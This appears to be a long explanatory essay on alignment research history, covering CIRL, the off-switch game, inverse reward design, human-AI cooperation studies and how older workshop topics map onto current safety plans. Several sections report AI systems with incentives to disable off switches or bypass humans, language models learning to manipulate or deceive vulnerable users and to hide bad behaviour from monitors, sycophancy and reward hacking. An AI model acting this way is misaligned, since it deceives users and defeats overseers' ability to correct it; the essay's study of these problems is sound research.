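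Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve. In CIRL the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this makes the problem much easier. A single planner can solve it by tracking the robot's beliefs about θ. Even so, the method at first worked only for tiny problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a faster method and tests it on a cooking task, in which a person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper calls the new method "still far" from handling the real world.

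Researchers later renamed these problems assistance games. In 2025, nine years after the original CIRL paper, Cassidy Laidlaw, Dragan and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who built with its help needed significantly fewer actions. The assistant is probably the closest CIRL has come to practical use.

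### When a robot should let people switch it off

The best-known result from this work concerns off switches. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so disabling its off switch helps it succeed, even if it has no survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell spoke about the problem at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* in June 2016, and a paper on it was online by November. He and his co-authors presented the paper at an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, and it appeared in the main track of IJCAI later that year.

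*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the tidying robot finds a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner needs them. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that they are rubbish.

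| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Owner needs them (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who never errs | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is best because the owner stops the robot only when stopping it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human whose goal it shares, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The result depends on the switch giving the robot information about whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the papers were worth, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

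People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls below zero once e passes about 0.43, and the robot does better by switching itself off. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident.

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
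|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

In the last row the robot is certain, so deferring can't improve its decision and any chance of error makes deferring worse. The paper's own model of error is more realistic, because the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

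σ² × A − |μ| × C

A measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. The second is what the robot would lose if her decisions were unrelated to the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't.

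Making the robot extremely unsure might seem safer because it would defer readily, but it would do little of use because it couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will be harder to preserve in more capable systems.

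### Obedience and confidence

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had examined the drawbacks of compliant robots in *Should Robots Have Off Switches?*, their poster at the Barcelona safety workshop in December 2016. In the example above, a robot that had to defer to an owner who was wrong half the time would have an expected value of −1, so she would do better to leave it switched off.

The three of them and Dragan published a fuller treatment, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the following summer in IJCAI's track on AI and autonomy. In it, a human gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. A robot that always obeys carries out all her mistaken orders, but one that works out her preferences from her orders can recognise a slip, such as an order to throw away a book she has always kept. Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot does at least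 as well on average as an obedient one, and does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of the person's concerns out of the model, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant concerns made the robot more obedient and did much less harm. The researchers recommended erring on the side of obedience and proposed a test for missing concerns. A robot using one standard estimation method should almost always follow a person's first order, so if it would refuse that order, its model is probably faulty.

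In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that an off switch should be a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should work even if the designers made serious errors in specifying the robot's beliefs and rewards. He suggested that a small, separately verified part of the system should watch for shutdown commands and be able to override everything else.

MIRI raised a related objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay about machines far more capable than any robot in these experiments. A machine that is unsure what people want can defer to them, but it might do better to study them first and then act on what it has learned. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Keeping it permanently unsure doesn't help, because the machine will learn from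 any behaviour that reveals what people want and has no reason to defer to people whose behaviour reveals nothing. It averages any doubt that no evidence could settle into a single goal, which it pursues as if it had been certain all along.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors recognised part of this problem themselves. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they noted that a robot with another source of the same information might prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide.

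A machine that stops deferring to people would do little harm if it had learned their wishes perfectly, but it is dangerous if it has become confident and is wrong about what they want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and might ask, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

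Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, tested the original result by relaxing its assumptions one at a time:

- **The game has only one round.** Suppose it has 100, and the human responds to a bad proposal by telling the robot to switch off. The robot may stay on and propose something better in the next round. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this, because an order to switch off then means that no other proposal is worth hearing.
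- **The human is rational.** People find long plans hard to judge, so a robot that proposes them should expect more mistakes and has more reason to ignore an order. Asking about one small step at a time reduces the errors.
- **Asking is free.** A robot that asks permission before it picks up every mug is useless, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

The remedy for the second problem makes the third worse. Gleave was still fairly hopeful. He doubted that strict obedience to correction was attainable or even desirable, and preferred a robot that asks only when it is really unsure. He accepted that such a robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated. Otherwise, a robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream could dismiss her request for chocolate as a failure to admit her true taste.

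Russell's group saw a machine's willingness to be switched off as a benefit of learning people's values well. MIRI wanted the off switch as protection in case that learning failed, and the theorem doesn't provide that protection.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumed that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational human even when it shares her goals.

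In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old kind, for version 1.0, or the new kind, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
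| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code is a good bet anyway, and she can now infer from a request for permission that the code is new.

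Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asked about both kinds of code when the person knew only the first digit of her version number, but the best assistant asked about only one kind when she knew the whole number. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also make it defer less often. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, because always deferring is then one of the best policies.

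In this game the assistant bypasses her only when that benefits her on average. A real assistant could have the wrong values in the table, and in those cases she would lose the chance to stop it. Garber and colleagues also assumed a single round and free feedback, both of which Freedman and Gleave had relaxed. Research on such games continues. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) revises the model again, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions.

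### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function, test it, and correct it until the robot behaves well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggested that the robot should treat the finished function as evidence of what its designer meant. They called the function she wrote a proxy for her true reward. Their method assumes that she would probably choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the places where she tested it:

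P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward that a robot following the proxy would earn in the test environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. This applies the same exponential rule as maximum-entropy IRL to writing a reward function.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and it later encounters lava. She wrote a reward function that ignores lava, but one that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. The robot should therefore consider both equally likely to be what she intended.

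Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. If crossing it saves 2 points' worth of time, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the shortcut gains 2 points on average, so a robot that maximises its average reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot score each route by the worst plausible reward function, which gives the shortcut −8, so the robot goes round.

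They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the easier tests the robot could identify each type of terrain, but in the harder ones it received only 50 numbers describing each square and had no category for lava. The cautious robots went into lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally, and avoided it reliably in the easier tests. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only grass, dirt and target squares. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots had to infer the true reward from the classifier's labels, which made it harder for them to work out what to be unsure about.

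The method makes the robot cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot could solve this by asking its designer further questions. Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell developed this idea into active inverse reward design, which Gleave and Shah presented at the Goal Specifications workshop in July 2018.

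*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training a program to buy flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight, a direct one for $7. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she forgot to penalise them because the program never wrongly chose one in training. Under the active method, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would select an $8 daytime flight and one that would select a $6 overnight flight. She chooses the first, and the program learns that she would pay at least $2 extra to avoid flying overnight. This comparison is useful because both options are worse than the $7 flight, and her final reward function shows only which flight is best, with little information about how she would rank the others.

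The program picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about her true reward. It can ask her to choose from a short list of complete reward functions, or to set the weights of a few features, such as price, while it fixes the rest. Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question on choices among 100 flights and on routes through a 10-by-10 grid. After about five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to better decisions in new environments than the original method, and carefully chosen questions did better still. CHAI's abstract of the July talk described both kinds of question and both tests, so the main work was complete by the workshop.

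All of the answers came from a simulated designer who made exactly the kind of errors the program expected, and real designers might not. The active method also can't learn the value of something absent from training, such as lava, so it would still need caution to deal with it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined the active method with caution. The distinction between a proxy and a true reward has lasted better than the algorithm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, begins with an unknown true reward and a proxy that the agent pursues instead.

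### Cooking with real people

Micah Carroll, Shah, Dragan and four colleagues tested their ideas on real people, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. They presented the study at the I3 workshop in June 2019 and in the main track of NeurIPS that December. In the game, two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They receive a joint score, as in CIRL, but both know the goal and are unsure how the other will behave.

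Researchers often train game-playing agents by having them play with copies of themselves. This can work badly in a cooperative game. For instance, an agent might learn always to walk clockwise round a narrow kitchen, as its copy does, and then get stuck when a person walks the other way. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and used behavioural cloning to train a model to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cook with this model. In the simulated tests, a second model, built from separate recordings, stood in for a new human partner.

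Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other agents, did very well with familiar partners but much worse with the human model. The agent trained with a human model did significantly better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online to each play with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model again did best on average, though by a smaller margin. It seemed to benefit mainly from adapting to how its partner played. Real people can adapt too, which may be why the other agents did less badly with them than with the model.

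The result shows that an agent can excel at a cooperative task and still be a poor partner for people. It is weaker evidence that the agent needs a model of human play. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, including unskilled ones, and used no human data. People scored higher in Overcooked with this agent than with one trained with a model that imitated human players, and they preferred it. Overcooked became a standard test of cooperation between people and AI.

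### Incentives to influence people

A machine that learns what people want may also be able to change what they want, or what they say they want. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied this problem in *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at the Barcelona workshop in December 2016. Their agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while still learning what the reward is, so it can gain by interfering with the learning.

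Suppose the owner is equally likely to ask the tidying robot to polish the table for 10 points or dust the shelves for 4. The robot can expect 7 points if it waits for her decision, but it earns 10 if it hides the duster so that she asks for polishing. Krakovna reported that Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive to influence her choice.

A robot in a CIRL game has less to gain from such a trick, because its score depends on what the human really wants, which was set at random at the start. At the end of the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that they expected their approach to avoid incentives to mislead the human. They were only partly right. In 2024 Scott Emmons and colleagues showed that when neither player sees everything, the best policy in an assistance game can include tampering with what the human observes.

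David Krueger and colleagues looked for similar incentives in ordinary machine learning. They presented this work in 2019 at an ICLR workshop on safe machine learning. The Future of Life Institute counted only five of the workshop's 35 papers, including theirs, as being about long-term safety or value alignment. Their example was a program that recommends articles. It can improve its predictions by learning what readers like, or by making readers more predictable, perhaps by driving away those with unusual tastes.

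The fuller version, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the program's performance. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough program to learn the behaviour, and pursued if the program does so. A program that optimises only its next prediction may never discover that it could change its readers, in which case the incentive to change them is present but hidden.

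Krueger and colleagues built simple tests in which an agent could give up reward now to improve its situation later. An agent trained only on immediate reward should not do this. When they added meta-learning, an outer training loop that adjusts how the agent learns, some agents began to do it. Changing the training method alone was enough to reveal the incentive. The intended behaviour returned when the agents were regularly moved between environments so that they didn't benefit from their own influence. In a simulated recommendation system, strong meta-learning also improved performance partly by changing the users.

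These were toy problems, but language models made the concern practical. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, for tasks such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else, so checking a sample of conversations would be likely to miss the problem. Further safety training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

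The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often that happens in real products. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested real people the same year. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model better at persuading the participants that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. After the training, participants accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

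A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and several other changes had together probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

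## Which lines of research did alignment leave behind?

Assistance games still appear mostly in research papers, and several other methods from the workshops are also missing from plans for aligning current AI systems. Researchers abandoned hardly any of these methods completely. More often, another field adopted the method, or alignment researchers kept its main idea under a different name.

### Workshop topics in current plans

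*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had presented work at the workshop Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning, and its last author, Anca Dragan, had helped to organise another workshop, Aligned Artificial Intelligence.

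The table compares their plan with 17 of the main workshop topics. Most come from the calls for papers, including those by Steinhardt in September 2016 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017. Two come from Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), which lists the subjects of a workshop she co-organised. A topic counts as a match if the plan has a section on the same problem or its summary lists it as something to work on, whatever the wording. Briefer mentions do not count, but the last column notes some of them.

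| Topic | Workshop | Match in the 2025 plan? | Form it takes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 | Yes | Robust training |
| Awareness of a system's own limits | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 | Yes | Uncertainty |
| Monitoring | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 | Yes | Monitoring, largely by other AI systems |
| Human feedback and oversight | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | Yes | Amplified oversight |
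| Users who make mistakes | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | Yes | Human biases |
| Reward hacking | Goal Specifications, 2018 | Yes | Specification gaming |
| Active learning | Interactive Machine Learning, 2016 | Yes | A technique for robust training |
| Interpretability | Human in the Loop Learning, 2019 | Yes | Interpretability |
| Lifelong learning | Human in the Loop Learning, 2021 | Yes | Continual learning |
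| Demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | No | Demonstrations appear as a costlier alternative to ratings |
| Demonstrations without recorded actions | Imitation, Intent, and Interaction, 2019 | No | |
| Inferring the intentions of several agents | Imitation, Intent, and Interaction, 2019 | No | Harm from interactions between agents is out of scope |
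| Live human feedback in reinforcement learning | Interactive Machine Learning, 2016 | No | A related method appears under limited optimisation |
| Reward shaping | Goal Specifications, 2018 | No | |
| Goals given as pictures, speech or sketches | Goal Specifications, 2018 | No | |
| Side effects | Safe ML, 2019 | No | |
| Safe exploration | Safe ML, 2019 | No | Less exploration appears as a way to avoid reward hacking |

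The nine matches are mostly problems that any learning system might have, while most of the unmatched topics are ways of teaching a robot or a game-playing program. Side effects and safe exploration are exceptions, since both were among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Shah and colleagues' plan favoured methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training process and that already had experimental support, so it is not a survey of the field. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead sketches safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for gaps that researchers in established fields could fill. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the questions in its agenda for the Alignment Project, a research fund, were about scalable oversight and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Human oversight is therefore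 prominent in both agendas. However, the institute explained in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thought researchers underrated, so its list is better evidence of what it wanted to fund than of what most researchers were doing. The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

### Scores given while the agent acts

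The best-known method for learning from live scores is TAMER, which learns to predict them. In 2018 Garrett Warnell and colleagues replaced its simple predictor with a deep neural network. After 15 minutes of human feedback, their agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

TAMER assumes that a person's score depends only on the action and the situation. James MacGlashan, Michael Littman and colleagues found in 2017 that it also depends on how the agent has been behaving. They designed a method called COACH, which treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage:

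A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of what the agent usually does there. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the tidying robot always leaves cups on the table, which is worth 4 to its owner, and then puts one in the sink, which is worth 6. The advantage is 2, so she praises it. Once the robot always uses the sink, the advantage falls to 0 and she stops. If she recorded her silence as a score of zero, TAMER would lower its estimate of the sink's value. COACH changes the policy in proportion to the score, so a zero does not change the new habit. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours.

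Researchers have not clearly settled which assumption suits people better, and Karalus and Lindner (2021) treated the question as open in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*. They also let the trainer explain a bad score, for instance by naming a better action. This made TAMER learn faster, especially early in training. However, no people took part in their experiments. Because human feedback was expensive, they used a trained program to imitate it and varied the frequency and quality of its feedback.

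Live feedback also makes it unclear what a score refers to. If the owner presses "bad" just after the robot drops a book and picks up a cup, she could mean either action or the whole sequence. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) identified this as a general difficulty in work from robotics, human–computer interaction and game AI between 2010 and 2019. Research on live scores continued in those fields after alignment researchers largely turned to preference comparisons.

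The best-supported reason for the change from live feedback to comparisons is that live feedback takes too much of the trainer's time. Karalus and Lindner pointed out that an agent may need millions of episodes and that nobody can watch it for weeks. People can compare recorded behaviour later, and they judge both options by the same standard.

Part of TAMER's design has since returned in work on language models. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If the final result determines its reward for both steps, it may learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained agents so that later results did not affect the reward for an earlier step. Instead, an overseer judged each step by how useful it looked. Shah and colleagues report that this prevented several kinds of multi-step reward hacking, including the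 kind in the coding example.

TAMER similarly relies on the trainer to foresee the consequences of actions. Shah and colleagues trace the newer method to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, so it probably developed separately from TAMER. They also warn that a simple version of the method could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Scoring an agent's action after it happens is too late if the action is disastrous. At the 2016 workshop The Future of Interactive Machine Learning, David Abel and his colleagues presented a way for a person to stop an agent before it acts. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program placed between the agent and its surroundings. The program changes only what the agent observes and which of its actions take effect.

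One of their examples is a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava:

1. The person blocks the move, so the agent stays where it is.
2. The program gives the agent a reward of −200 or lower, as if it had fallen in.
3. The program records the move and blocks it automatically next time.

On a small grid, the person can stop watching once the program has recorded every dangerous move.

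The person does not need to know the exact value of every action. Suppose her estimates are never wrong by more than β, and she blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. She never blocks the best action, because at worst she rates it β too low and another action β too high, which puts it only 2β below the highest estimate. Any action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. With β = 1 and estimates of 9, 7.5 and 4 for three places to put a vase, she would block only the third.

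Abel and colleagues tested the idea in Catcher, a simple game in which they counted moving the paddle too fast as a catastrophe. They ran 16 trials of 400,000 actions each. By the end, an unprotected agent played almost as well as a protected one, but its total return was about five times worse because of its earlier mistakes. A program checked the speed limit in place of a person, so the experiment did not test whether people can spot danger in time.

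In a larger environment nobody can list every dangerous action, so a classifier has to learn from the person's decisions and eventually replace her. Abel and colleagues foresaw several problems. She might have to watch for a very long time before the classifier had enough examples. A fast car needs to brake well before an obstacle, so blocking only the final action would be useless. The agent's behaviour would also keep changing, which would lead it into situations unlike those in the classifier's training data.

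William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans built such a classifier in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person supervised an agent for four hours while it played Atari games. The classifier then prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complicated ones, and the agent found situations in which the classifier failed. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their version would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

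Alignment researchers have largely absorbed this work into monitoring and AI control, the practice of limiting the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong goals. Shah and colleagues propose a system in which an automatic monitor that needs little computing power checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. As in 2017, automation saves most of the human labour. They also suggest that agents ask users to approve consequential actions, such as an expensive purchase.

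The main difference is in how the blocked agent learns. Abel's program punished the agent for every blocked action, which encouraged it to avoid danger but could also encourage it to avoid detection. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor as a training signal because the system may learn to hide bad behaviour. The failures that Saunders and colleagues found in 2017 were an early, fairly mild example of this problem.

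### Demonstrations without recorded actions

A video of someone putting cups in a cupboard shows where the cups go, but not the commands a robot's arm would need to do the same. Ordinary behavioural cloning needs those commands. Imitation from observation, one of the main subjects of the I3 workshop, is meant to work without them. Faraz Torabi gave a talk there on one method, according to the programme from ICML (2019).

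Torabi, Warnell and Peter Stone adapted the adversarial training described earlier. Their discriminator examines a state and the one that follows it, rather than a state and an action. The robot practises until its changes of state look like the expert's. The researchers reported results comparable to those of methods that had access to the expert's actions.

They had also developed a more direct approach, in which the robot first experiments to learn which action leads from one state to another. It uses this knowledge to guess the missing actions in a demonstration and then copies them.

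OpenAI applied a similar approach to Minecraft in 2022. Its researchers recorded about 2,000 hours of play with every key press and mouse movement, and trained a network to infer these actions from the video. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from the labelled video to imitate the players. After further training with reinforcement learning, the second network could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

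The work has kept growing in robotics, where recordings that include actions are scarce and videos of people are plentiful. Nvidia trained GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoid robots, partly on videos with inferred actions.

Alignment researchers had less use for the method once they turned to language models. A language model's actions are its words, so a written demonstration already contains all of them. The plan by Shah and colleagues also covers non-physical tasks. Even for robots, the method helps mainly with copying what a person did, and it may still leave her reasons unclear.

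### Allowing for people's biases

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually treats human mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Evans's *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* gives the example of a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever is about to happen. Suppose a smoker divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. A cigarette gives her 4 points of pleasure at once and 10 points of harm two days later.

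| When she considers it | Pleasure | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 4 / 8 = 0.50 | 10 / 10 = 1.00 | −0.50 |
| With the cigarette in her hand | 4 / 1 = 4.00 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | +0.67 |

A woman plans not to smoke and then smokes. A robot that assumes people make only random mistakes would conclude that she likes smoking more than she minds the harm, and might buy her cigarettes. Evans reported that such inferences can be wrong by any amount, even in simple cases of temptation or procrastination. In these cases, a robot could recover her real preferences if it allowed for the possibility that she discounts the future in a way that leads her to break her plans, or that she plans only a few steps ahead.

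A robot that infers what people want from their behaviour needs prior assumptions about which biases they might have. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A person who eats cake may like it and choose well, or hate it and always choose the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and they showed that preferring the simpler explanation does not reliably lead to the right one.

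In 2019, Shah, Dragan and two colleagues tried to learn human biases from data. They trained a network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, then used it to infer her reward. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned only approximately, and its errors outweighed the benefit. They concluded that robots would need some built-in knowledge of these biases for the foreseeable future.

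These two results are the best-supported reason why the work slowed down, but alignment researchers have not abandoned it. Shah and colleagues cite both Evans's work and the 2019 study as possible ways to correct human ratings, but only if biases turn out to be a problem in practice. They may already be a problem, since the same plan describes reward models that favour longer answers and answers that agree with the user. The reward model may cause some of this, because informative answers tend to be long and it may have learned to reward length instead of information. But tired raters may also prefer longer answers, and more data from the same raters would not correct that.

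Since 2024, models of bias have also returned in the training of language models. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues based a training method, KTO, on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses. Evans had included prospect theory among the biases that IRL should account for. KTO needs only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad, and it matched or beat methods based on comparisons for models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It uses prospect theory to set how strongly each judgement changes the language model, whereas Evans wanted to correct for people's biases and infer what they would prefer on reflection.

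### Stopping short of the highest score

Limiting how hard a robot pursues a flawed reward can also make it safer. This approach, called mild optimisation, was one of the eight topics in MIRI's 2016 agenda, and the agenda's co-author Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilisation the same year. The robot starts with a distribution of actions that people might take. It ranks them by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. At q = 1 the robot only imitates people, and as q shrinks its behaviour approaches ordinary maximisation.

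The method comes with a guarantee. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from imitation

Suppose one person in 10,000 tidies a room by throwing everything out of the window. This gets the highest score because it leaves the floor completely clear, but it does 1,000 points of damage.

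| Robot's method | Chance of using the window | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Quantilisation, q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Maximisation | 1 | 1,000 |

The guarantee can be no better than the human behaviour it is based on. For example, if one person in ten used the window, the robot could use it every time.

Ryan Carey presented a test of quantilisation at the Safe ML workshop in 2019. He modified three simulated tasks (Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball) so that the stated reward differed from the real one, and quantilisation outperformed the methods he compared it with. But his analysis showed that its advantage depends on the conditions. Quantilisation offers the best guarantee if the demonstrations are good enough and the stated reward overestimates performance. If the reward underestimates performance, either pure imitation or full optimisation has a better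 guarantee.

Quantilisation is the closest of the five to being abandoned. Shah and colleagues do not expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. Their objection is reasonable, but they also note that most methods of this kind remain untested on frontier systems, so the case against quantilisation rests mostly on argument rather than measurement.

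Best-of-n sampling, which is common in work on language models, is very similar to quantilisation. A model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so it can become at most n times as likely as it was before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as quantilisation with q = 0.1. The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning from human feedback sets no fixed limit of this kind, so an answer with a high enough reward can become far more than ten times as likely.

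In 2024 Michael Cohen, Stuart Russell and colleagues identified a weakness in the KL approach. The original model only predicts what people would do. Its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that no careful person would take. A capable agent could then choose such an action and incur only a small KL penalty. Quantilisation would have much the same weakness if its human distribution came from a language model. Cohen and colleagues proved their main results for idealised agents, and found some signs of the problem when they trained a real language model.

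### Did language models and cheap comparisons displace the rest?

A common explanation for these changes is that researchers moved to language models, for which comparisons were cheap to collect, and no longer needed the other methods. Shah and colleagues give some support for this, noting that rating an answer is usually easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that comparing several answers provides information that a single demonstration does not.

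The explanation works best for live scores, since comparisons can replace them without a person having to watch the agent. Even there it is incomplete, because KTO learns from separate judgements of single answers and performs about as well as methods that use comparisons. For language models, the important change may have been that people no longer had to give feedback while the agent was acting.

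The shift to language models trained on human comparisons is a much weaker explanation for why alignment left behind blocking and models of bias. Saunders and colleagues reported the gaps in their classifier and the human labour it required in 2017, and the main difficulties with inferring biases had been published by mid-2019, before OpenAI published its first language models trained on human comparisons that September. Comparisons did not solve either problem. They can even make bias more important, because a reward model learns the raters' consistent errors.

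The move to language models is enough to explain why alignment research left imitation from observation behind, and the price of comparisons had little to do with it. Quantilisation might have benefited from language models, because it needs a distribution of human-like actions. This is hard to obtain for a robot, but a model trained on human writing provides one for text.

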